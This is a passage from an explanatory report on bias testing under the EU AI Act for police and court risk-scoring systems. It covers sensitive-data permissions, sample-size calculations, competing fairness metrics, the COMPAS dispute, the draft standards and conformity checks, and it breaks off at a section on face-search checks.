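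Separating controls from tests is useful because a company could complete the whole middle column without measuring any bias. An assessor who asked for both columns would notice. The grid also gives model design and use as much prominence as data, unlike Article 10. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their scheme as exhaustive, and they illustrated it with a system from the car industry. A probation score would be a harder case, because nobody can observe every offence that a person on probation commits, whereas engineers can usually see whether a car has braked in time.

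## When may a developer use data on race, religion or health to test for bias?

The provider of a high-risk system may use data on race, religion or health only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under six conditions. The Omnibus added this permission to the Act in July 2026, as Article 4a. It already applies, although the duty to examine systems for bias starts only in December 2027.

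### Why a bias test needs sensitive data

The developers of the probation score must know each person's ethnic group to compare false positive rates between groups. They need the same data to find out whether a seemingly neutral fact is a proxy for ethnicity. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, the legal scholar Marvin van Bekkum (2024) gives a fictional example based on a real Dutch audit. In his example, software looks for students who wrongly claim the higher grant for living away from home, using their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Only data on the students' ethnic origin can show whether the software flags some groups more often.

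The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits the use of *special categories of data*. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these as data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can compare errors for women and men, or for young and old people, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Before the AI Act, developers who wanted to use data on ethnic origin mainly had to rely on each person's explicit consent. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed developers to use such data to test AI for bias.

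Many European police forces do not record ethnicity, so their files may give a developer nothing to test with. Data on nationality and country of birth are easier to obtain but do not identify minority citizens born in the country. The Court of Justice has held that no single criterion determines a person's ethnic origin.

### What Article 4a allows

Article 4a replaces Article 10(5) of the original Act and keeps its six conditions. For the probation score, they might work like this:

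| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The team shows that a test based on postcodes would miss the bias |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Codes replace names, and staff cannot copy the data into other projects |
| Strict, documented access for authorised people bound to confidentiality | Three named testers have access, and a log records each use |
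| No transmission to, or access by, other parties | The company does not pass the data to another vendor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The team deletes the data on ethnic origin after correcting the score |
| Written reasons why sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data would not do | The company adds them to its records of data processing |

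Van Bekkum draws the meaning of "strictly necessary" from the Court of Justice's case law, under which a measure fails if a less intrusive one would also serve the purpose effectively. The measure's purpose and limits must also be precise. The probation team would have to name the bias it suspects, such as more false positives for one minority, describe the comparison it plans, and collect no more data than that comparison needs. It could not collect data on ethnic origin, religion and health just to see whether anything looked unfair.

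A provider must keep its technical file for ten years but must delete the data on ethnic origin much sooner. A regulator who doubts a bias test in 2031 may therefore be able to read the results but not repeat the calculation. The provider may also have to collect the data again when it retrains the score.

The Act also leaves unclear which biases a provider may look for. Article 4a(1) refers to the duties in Article 10, which concern data sets. Van Bekkum therefore read the old permission as covering bias in the training, validation and testing data, but not bias that comes from the model or from how people use it. This reading follows the text closely, but it would make the permission much less useful, because the technical file must include accuracy for specific groups and measures of discriminatory impact. A provider could reply that running the score on the test data and comparing the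 errors examines those data, which seems the more sensible reading.

Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council explain in Recital 9 of the Omnibus that a deployer's actions can also cause bias and that systems outside the high-risk class can be biased too. A probation service may now use sensitive data to test how a score performs on its own clients. The maker of a crime map, which has no duty to look for bias, may use such data to do so voluntarily. Article 4a(2) covers any bias likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and it does not refer to data sets. On its wording, a deployer may therefore look for more kinds of bias than the provider of the same system.

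Under its last sentence, the extension "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias, so the map company can decline to test, and a police force that does not record ethnicity need not start. But providers of high-risk systems still have their duty under Article 10, and a company with good reason to suspect ethnic bias in its score will now find it harder to argue that it had no legal way to check.

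### Permission before obligation

The old permission to use this data was part of the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027. If it had stayed there, developers could not have relied on it until their duties began. The legislators moved it to Chapter I of the Act, which already applied, and explained in Recital 9 that providers should be able to prepare.

Developers can already use the permission in Article 4a, about sixteen months before they have to test, though its exact start date is slightly unclear. Under the wording of Article 113, it took effect with the Omnibus on 27 July 2026, but Recital 9 ties it to the date the AI Act itself starts to apply, which for most of the Act was 2 August 2026.

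The Dutch probation service planned to investigate possible discrimination in its reoffending score, OxRec. As a deployer, it could rely on Article 4a(2) if it needed data on ethnic origin. But that permission covers only AI systems and models, and the service has argued that OxRec is not AI. If it is right, it would need another legal ground for using such data.

### How the permission fits with data protection law

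A developer who meets the six conditions must still comply with data protection law. The GDPR usually applies to private companies. The Law Enforcement Directive applies to police forces, prosecutors and probation services when they process data for criminal justice purposes. Article 10 of that directive allows them to use sensitive data only where strictly necessary, with appropriate safeguards, and on one of three grounds, such as authorisation by EU or national law.

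Article 4a is meant to provide that authorisation. Recital 70 of the original Act, which explained the permission, mentioned only the GDPR and the data protection law for EU institutions. Recital 9 of the Omnibus adds the directive, which gives police forces that build or test their own tools a more secure legal position. The recital does not say whether testing software for bias is a criminal justice purpose. If it is not, the GDPR may govern a police force's test as well, but the six conditions are the same under both laws.

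Under the GDPR, a company also needs an ordinary legal basis, as it does for any personal data. Van Bekkum considers the most plausible one to be the provider's legal obligation to examine its data for bias. That obligation applies only from December 2027, and never to those who rely on Article 4a(2). Without it, a public body could use its public task as the basis, and a company its *legitimate interests*, a GDPR ground that requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people concerned. People can object in both cases, and if many did, the remaining records might no longer represent the group.

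### How legislators restored the strict test

The European Commission had wanted a looser rule. Its proposal of 19 November 2025, published by the Council of the EU, kept the six conditions but dropped the word "strictly". It would have let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where "necessary", and everyone else where "necessary and proportionate".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, replied on 20 January 2026 in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the wider permission in principle. They reasoned that using sensitive data creates risks for the people in the test, but that an undetected bias may pose a wider risk to everyone the system later assesses. They also accepted that no list of high-risk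 systems can include every system capable of serious harm.

But they recommended restoring the strict necessity requirement for all developers and users, and limiting the permission for systems outside the high-risk class to cases where the possible harm from bias is "sufficiently serious". They asked for examples of such systems. They also warned that the word "may" in the draft left it unclear whether the legislators were creating a duty to test.

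The Parliament and the Council accepted most of this. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, they reinstated strict necessity for both high-risk and other systems after the Commission had deliberately lowered the threshold. They added the sentence ruling out a new duty, and an example of a tool that risk-scores applications for public permits or licences. They did not adopt the words "sufficiently serious". Instead, Article 4a(2) requires that the bias be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Almost any ethnic bias in a police tool could meet that description, so preventing abuse will depend mainly on the strict necessity test.

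The looser wording would probably have changed little for police forces, because the Law Enforcement Directive requires strict necessity anyway. It would have mattered more for the companies that supply them. The EDPB and EDPS say data protection authorities will be the main supervisors of how police forces and suppliers use sensitive data under Article 4a. The EDPB and the Commission also announced joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, to be published in 2026.

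### How many records does a test need?

Strict necessity limits the number of people whose data a developer may use, but too small a sample cannot reveal the bias. A *power analysis* calculates the smallest sample that is likely to reveal a difference of a given size. Suppose the probation score wrongly flags 10% of non-reoffenders in a minority and 5% in the majority. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. With equal numbers from both groups, a standard formula gives the number of non-reoffenders it needs from each:

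n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false finding, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The next part measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The formula then divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size.

Only people who did not reoffend count towards the 430. If 60% of the minority did not reoffend, the team needs about 720 minority members. If the minority makes up 3% of the records, the team needs about 24,000 records in total.

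The company's 20,000 files would contain only about 360 non-reoffenders from this minority. The team trained the score on those files, so testing the score on them would make it look better than it is. A separate test set of 2,000 people would contain about 36 of these non-reoffenders, which is far too few to test for bias.

The team can reduce the total by using every majority record instead of an equal number from each group. It would then need roughly 190 to 290 non-reoffenders from the minority, or about 11,000 to 16,000 records in all, depending on the statistical method and on which group has the higher error rate. It could also test only for larger gaps, such as 20% versus 10%, which takes about 200 non-reoffenders per group but might miss smaller biases. Merging several minorities would give the team a larger group to test, but the average could hide a high error rate in one of them.

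Even with the smaller totals, a developer must learn the ethnic origin of thousands of people to find a few hundred from the minority, unless the files already show who belongs to it. That is hard to reconcile with strict necessity. But the calculation is also the developer's best evidence that it needs data on so many people, provided it does the calculation before collecting the data. Once it has found the minority's members, it can delete the sensitive data on everyone not needed for the comparison.

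### Can a developer avoid sensitive data?

The first condition obliges a developer to consider other data before turning to sensitive data. None of the usual substitutes works for every system.

A developer could use proxies, such as surnames or postcodes, to guess ethnic origin. Wrong guesses usually make a bias look smaller than it is. In the example above, if only 70% of the people assigned to the minority belong to it, and the others have the majority's error rate, the minority's measured false positive rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3.5, and detecting it takes nearly twice as many people. The developer also needs some real data on ethnic origin to check how often the guesses are right. A guess attached to an identifiable person is probably still data about that person's ethnic origin, so using proxies may not avoid Article 4a.

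A developer who uses neighbourhood statistics doesn't have to guess about individuals, but the statistics may describe the wrong people. Van Bekkum notes that in the student grants case, public figures by postcode cover the general population, not just the students who received a grant. People on probation may also differ from their neighbours.

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Engineers can use them to try out a test without exposing anyone's details. But a developer needs a representative sample of real sensitive data to create them, and may have to rely on Article 4a to use that sample. Synthetic data also don't solve the problem of small groups, because generating 430 artificial people from 36 real ones adds no new evidence about how the score treats the minority.

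Developers can test face recognition on photographs of volunteers who state their own ethnic origin, because they only need to know whose face is in each picture. Testing a reoffending score, however, requires people on probation whose later record is known. Their consent may not be valid if they fear that refusing will count against them. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse. If people with the worst experience of the police refuse most often, the test may miss the errors that affect them.

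**Trusted third parties.** A national statistics office may already hold data on people's origin. The condition on other parties clearly stops a provider from passing on its sensitive data, so companies could not build a shared database of ethnic origin for bias tests. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still receive data, at least in anonymised form, from a body that collected them lawfully.

A safer arrangement would keep the sensitive data at the statistics office. The company or the probation service would send the office coded scores and outcomes, and the office would link them to its own data and return only a table of error rates for each group. The developer would never hold data on anyone's ethnic origin. This works only if national law allows the office to link the records and the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person from the table. Many offices may also have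 records only of where people or their parents were born.

It is harder to say whether an outside auditor may see the data. If the company collected the data itself, showing it to an auditor looks like access by another party, even if the auditor works under contract and never removes it from the company's computers. A strict reading would let the auditor see the error rates but not the underlying records. The same doubt applies to a cloud company that stores the data. For the probation score, the company might therefore do better to have the auditor observe the test and check the code on artificial records, while its own authorised staff handle the real ones.

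## How much bias is too much, and who decides?

The AI Act sets no limit on how far a system's error rates may differ between groups, and it names no measure of fairness. A developer cannot satisfy every measure, because the common ones conflict when groups have different recorded reoffending rates. EU discrimination law does not specify which measure to use either. The Act leaves much of the detail to committees that write technical standards, and neither of the two standards that matter most for bias was final in early December 2026.

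### Three measures of fairness

Most of the argument about risk scores concerns three measures. *Equal selection rates* means the system flags the same share of each group. *Equal error rates* means the groups have the same false positive and false negative rates. *Equal predictive value* means a flag is right equally often in each group. The table shows all three for the invented program from the earlier error-rate table, which scored 1,000 people in each group.

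| Measure | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | No |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% | No |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% | Yes |
| Predictive value | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% | Yes |

Which measure matters depends on the use. A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about false positives. A judge needs predictive value to be equal across ethnic groups. Otherwise, "high risk" would mean something different for each group, and the judge would have to know the defendant's ethnicity to interpret it.

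Equal selection rates make most sense when arrest records are unreliable, because, unlike error rates, they do not depend on arrests as a measure of who offended. But if women in one group really faced more danger from domestic violence, a risk score with equal selection rates would lead police to miss some of the women who most needed protection.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that a group's error rates depend on who is in the group as well as on how the system treats each person. Suppose police start arresting 500 more people from group A for trivial offences, none of whom reoffends or gets a flag. The group's false positive rate falls from 20% (100 of 500 people who don't reoffend) to 10% (100 of 1,000), although the program treats nobody better than before. Equal predictive value can also mislead. A developer could deliberately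 ignore information that distinguishes low-risk members of a minority from the rest and still produce flags that are right equally often across groups.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute about these measures concerns COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It did not use race as an input. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They checked who faced new charges within two years and treated medium and high scores as a prediction of reoffending.

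| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Predictive value** | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a medium or high score. The program's mistakes about white defendants were more often low scores for people who did reoffend.

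The developer, Northpointe, rejected this conclusion. Its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that the program predicted about equally well for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so these scores were, if anything, wrong slightly more often for white defendants. They argued that ProPublica's error rates did not account for the two groups' different reoffending rates.

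ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly. ProPublica divided the 805 Black defendants who were wrongly flagged by the 1,795 who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's measure divides the same 805 by the 2,174 who had a medium or high score. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and that difference made it very hard for COMPAS to do well on both measures.

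### Why the measures conflict

*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that a group's false positive rate (FPR) can be calculated from three other numbers: the share of the group that reoffends (p), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR).

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. The program rightly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each person it rightly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others on average, so multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

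Suppose a score has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in two groups, but half of the first group reoffends and only 30% of the second:

- First group: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 43%
- Second group: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 19%

If each group has 1,000 members, 300 people in the second group reoffend and the program flags 195 of them. With a predictive value of 60%, it flags 325 people in total, so 130 of the 700 who do not reoffend (about 19%) get a false alarm. In the first group, about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend (about 43%) get one. No developer can remove this gap in false alarm rates while keeping the other figures as they are.

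The developer could equalise the error rates instead, for example with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. A flag would then be correct 68% of the time in the first group but only 48% of the time in the second. Officers who treated every flag alike would supervise many people in the second group on weaker evidence.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the system predicts perfectly.

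This does not excuse every gap in false positive rates. If the reoffending rates were 42% and 40%, the same formula would give false positive rates of 31% and 29%, a difference few people would worry about. A vendor who says a 20-point gap is mathematically unavoidable should therefore have to show the reoffending rates that produce it.

Better prediction also narrows the gap in false positive rates. If the predictive value in the first example rose from 60% to 80%, the rates would fall to 16% and 7%. The gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 9, but the first group's rate would still be 2.3 times the second's. The improved system could therefore meet a limit on the difference and still fail a limit on the ratio.

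The formula also assumes that the records are accurate. Where they partly reflect policing, equal predictive value only means that flags predict *recorded* offences equally well, so Northpointe's defence is weaker than its arithmetic suggests. ProPublica's error rates are also less certain, because some of the people who "did not reoffend" may have reoffended without being caught.

### What discrimination law adds

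Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to look for bias likely to lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law". For police and courts, that law includes Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bans discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion and disability. The Law Enforcement Directive also forbids profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of special categories of data. The EU's equality directives mostly concern areas such as work, goods and services, but they contain the standard definitions of discrimination.

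*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A score that adds two points for a defendant's ethnic origin would be a clear case. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Using neighbourhood as an input could create such a disadvantage.

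Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, so disputes about risk scores will probably be about necessity, such as whether the probation score has to use a person's neighbourhood to predict well.

EU law has no fixed threshold for how large a disadvantage must be to suggest discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The court thought this gap did not appear large enough, but said a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. US employment regulators, by contrast, have a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate.

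The later case of *CHEZ* (2015) is closer to the problem of neighbourhood scores. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put the meters in a mostly Roma district six to seven metres above the ground, where residents could not read them. The company said this prevented tampering. The Court of Justice held that the practice could be discriminatory even though it applied to everyone in the district, and that the disadvantage did not have to be especially serious. Police who treat a whole district as suspect could therefore be discriminating even if their software does not use data on ethnicity.

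The law does not specify a fairness metric, because judges decide discrimination cases on their facts, including who is comparable with whom, what the disadvantage is and whether it is justified. One person may complain about being flagged at all, which concerns selection rates, and another about being flagged wrongly. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that software cannot replace this judgment. They propose giving judges a standard statistic as a starting point. It compares each group's share of the favourable and unfavourable outcomes among otherwise similar people, such as those with the same number of convictions.

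Discrimination law also limits how developers can repair a biased score. The simplest way to equalise false positive rates is to use a different cut-off for each ethnic group, for example 8 for one group and 7 for another. Two people who scored 7 would then receive different supervision because of their ethnic origin, which looks like direct discrimination. EU law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but it is doubtful that this covers separate cut-offs in criminal justice. Developers face less legal risk if they improve the data, remove a doubtful input or change the cut-off for everyone.

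### The two draft standards

The standards for the Act come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is preparing prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18284 on data sets, where "pr" marks a draft.

James Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for both, presented their outlines in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). The bias draft had chapters on how bias appears, how to manage and assess it, and how to reduce it or its impact. The section on measures of bias, where the central choice between the metrics above would belong, still carried the note "help welcomed" less than two and a half years before the duties begin. The draft may have changed a great deal since then.

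The data draft covered the stages of a data set's life, from planning and collection through labelling to release, maintenance and retirement. It also covered keeping test data independent of training data. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes planned metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. A metric for representativeness would help developers, who now have only the Act's words "sufficiently representative", but a system trained on representative data can still have unequal error rates.

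Neither draft was going to explain when a developer may use sensitive data to test for bias. Davenport said this was because the Act allowed such use but did not require it, and because the committee lacked the knowledge to standardise terms such as "strictly necessary".

Progress has been slow. The working group reviewed both drafts at a workshop in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still showed both as under development. The German standards body DIN lists a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026. National bodies normally publish such drafts for a *public enquiry*, so the enquiry had probably begun or was about to begin. The data standard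 shows no similar sign of progress.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any stakeholder in a member country may comment in a public enquiry without belonging to that country's standards body. This can take time. For example, the first enquiry on the quality management standard drew 1,288 comments and did not get enough votes in favour.

To have the standards ready by the end of 2026, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and to let a standard skip the final vote if its enquiry succeeds. Comments from the enquiry would then be held for the next version. The first version of the bias standard could therefore be published unchanged even if a rights group made a valid objection to its choice of metric. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster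 procedure could undermine consensus. Both drafts now seem certain to miss the end-of-2026 target.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will review each standard after publication and cite it in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the Act. The bias standard would need this citation before providers that followed it could benefit from the *presumption of conformity*, the legal assumption that they comply with the Act. Regulators could still show that a provider did not comply.

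Without a cited standard, the company behind the probation score must explain why a gap of, say, five points in false positive rates is acceptable. If a standard were cited, the company could show that it had followed the prescribed method, and the regulator would have to explain why that was not enough. The presumption concerns only the AI Act's requirements, so it would not settle a discrimination claim by someone the score had harmed.

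### Should technical committees decide?

In *Standardised bias?*, Peter Davis and Rebecca Schmidt object that the Act hands difficult questions about values to bodies with mainly technical expertise. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer these questions itself, but it may never reach consensus among people with conflicting interests. It also risks writing a standard too vague to guide anyone, or too rigid for systems as different as face recognition and reoffending scores.

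Others object to who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies dominate the work and are writing the rules for their own products. In questions to the European Commission (2025), the campaign group said it had identified 143 participants in JTC 21, with more than half from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society.

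The European Commission disputes this. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But ETUC reports that only 146 of 195 eligible people answered the survey and that the sample may not be representative. The two counts may also classify people differently, since a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in one and a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check either count, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Even an accurate count would not show who does most of the drafting.

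The Commission's better argument is that the committee does not make the final decision. Commission officials attend its meetings, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard for quality management, partly because the standard used "risk" in a different sense from the Act. Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard proves inadequate, the Commission can consider writing its own *common specifications*, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

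These checks are real, but they are poorly suited to the choice of a fairness metric. The European Commission says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and complies with the law. Since the Act specifies no metric, several could comply equally well. The committee's choice among them might pass as technical, even though it determines whether errors fall more heavily on innocent suspects or potential victims.

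On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry, which had begun with a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Working documents are currently confidential. Following a 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice, the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them. A defence lawyer should therefore be able to read the final bias standard but not the arguments that shaped it.

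Technical experts would be hard to replace, because they know how to calculate error rates from small samples or find proxies in a data set. The committee could reduce the legitimacy problem by prescribing how to measure and report each kind of error, without declaring any gap acceptable. That would leave the judgment about rights to regulators and courts. But it would also give companies less certainty, and providing certainty is one of the main reasons for having standards.

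### How to make a score look fair

If a provider can choose how to measure bias, it can make its system look less biased, most simply by choosing which metric to report. For example, the vendor of the invented program above could publish only the two measures on which the groups are equal.

A provider can also choose the groups. Suppose a test includes equal numbers of non-reoffending men and women from a minority and from the majority, with these false positive rates:

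| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Majority | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Both groups together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A tool could give minority men three times as many false alarms as majority men, even though reports by ethnic group alone or by sex alone show no difference. Michael Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, and their paper *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) presents a method that searches large numbers of subgroups for such gaps. In criminal justice, many subgroups will be too small for a reliable result, so a provider may miss a gap without intending to hide it.

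A company that tests many versions of a system may also choose one whose bias looks small only by luck. Suppose a system's actual false positive rate for a minority is 20%, and the company tests it on 60 members of that minority who did not reoffend. By luck, the measured rate will be 12% or lower about 7% of the time. If the company tried 20 equally biased versions and their results were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one looked that good. Real versions tested on the same people would give more similar results, so the chance would be lower. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall call this kind of selection *D-hacking* (2024), by analogy with researchers who run many analyses and publish the one that works. They stress that it can happen by accident. Testing the chosen version once more on new people would usually expose it.

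Deliberately selected test data is harder to detect. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020), Kazuto Fukuchi, Satoshi Hara and Takanori Maehara present an algorithm that picks a subset of real cases to publish. An unfair system appears fair on this subset, which is so similar to the full data that the selection is hard to detect with statistical checks. The study shows that such fraud is possible but does not show that any supplier of police software has committed it.

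A provider could make the first two tricks much harder by publishing the four counts from the COMPAS table for every group and the main combinations of groups. Anyone could then calculate all the measures and argue about which one matters. But complete counts from a hand-picked sample would still mislead, so somebody other than the provider needs to choose the test cases or compare them with the full records. The Act leaves most testing before sale to providers.

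## Who checks that the duties are met?

For most police and court systems, the provider checks its own work before the sale, and nobody else has to approve the result. Face recognition for the police is the main exception. National authorities can inspect any of these systems, but in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will enforce the Act.

Suppose a company sells a police force two new products in 2028. One scores how likely arrested people are to reoffend, and the other compares faces on CCTV with police photographs. The Act provides for these checks:

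| Stage | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Conformity assessment | The company for the score, usually a public authority for the face search |
| Before sale and before use | Registration in an EU database | The company, then the police |
| Before first use | Fundamental rights impact assessment | The police |
| Targeted search for a known suspect's face | Authorisation | A court, or an authority whose decisions a court can review |
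| Before acting on a face match | Separate confirmation by two people, with possible exceptions | The police |
| During use | Monitoring for faults and incidents | The police and the company |
| At any time | Inspection | The market surveillance authority |

### The provider's own check

Under Article 43, providers of the law enforcement and court systems in points 6 and 8 of Annex III check their own compliance through a procedure called *internal control*. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks its technical file against the rules on risk, data and accuracy, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs the declaration of conformity. For the reoffending score, the same company chooses the bias measure, sets the pass mark, runs the test and decides whether the score passes. The person who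 signs need not be independent of the development team.

The provider also decides whether its product is high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. That study predates the final Act and the Commission's draft guidelines, so the share may now be lower.

The legislators explained in Recital 125 that outside assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to police and court systems without a new law. Self-assessment is common for ordinary goods, where customers notice many of the faults that a manufacturer misses, but a suspect is much less likely to notice a wrong score.

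### Who assesses face recognition for the police

For the biometric systems in point 1, a provider that has fully applied harmonised technical standards may choose internal control. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. The notified body examines the quality system and the technical file. It can demand access to the training and test data and run its own tests.

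When the customer is a police force, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the company can't choose a lenient commercial assessor. But the authority may later have to investigate a product it approved, and it needs staff who can test face recognition.

Biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can need an outside assessor, as recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, confirms. One benefit of the standards being late is that a company that sells face recognition to the police cannot assess its own product until the Commission cites them. Once it does, the duties will be clearer, but companies that follow the standards will be able to avoid the outside check.

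### A register the public cannot read

The company must register each product in an EU database before selling it, and the police must register their use of it. Under Article 26(8), a police force may not use a high-risk system that isn't in the database. Most of the database is public, but Article 49(4) puts law enforcement systems in a secure section that only the Commission and the national authorities responsible for police AI can read.

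A closed entry names the company, the product, its intended purpose, its status and the countries where it is available. The police force adds its own name and a link to the company's entry. Compared with a public entry, the closed one omits:

- the description of the data the system uses and how it works;
- any certificate from an outside assessor;
- the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use;
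- the summaries of the police force's impact assessments.

These omissions may limit the damage if someone hacks the database, but the need for secrecy from the public doesn't explain them, because the public cannot read this section anyway. As a result, an authority can learn from the database that a reoffending score exists, but not whether the company tested it for bias. If a police tool is exempt from the high-risk rules through the filter, its entry doesn't state which of the four conditions the provider relies on, so the authority has to request the provider's assessment.

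Court tools under point 8 are listed in the public part of the EU database, along with their instructions for use. But under the draft guidelines, software that scores reoffending risk for criminal courts falls under point 6, so its entry is not public. A defendant could therefore look up the software a judge used to find precedents, but not the software that produced the defendant's risk score.

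### The police force's impact assessment

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Gardhouse and colleagues say this duty mainly concerns credit and insurance. But the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces covers public bodies that use any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure.

For the reoffending score, the police would describe when officers consult it, how often and for how long they plan to use it, and which groups it is likely to affect. They would set out the specific risks, such as longer detention for members of a minority for which the score has a high false positive rate. They must also explain who oversees the score, what they will do if the harm occurs and how people can complain.

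The police send the results to the market surveillance authority using a questionnaire template that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. The Omnibus lets the police refer to their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it. In similar cases they may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work, but a force that copies the provider's analysis adds little to the provider's own check.

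The police do not need the authority's approval under Article 27, and they do not have to publish the assessment. But Article 28 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires them to consult the data protection regulator before some high-risk uses of personal data.

### Checks on a face search

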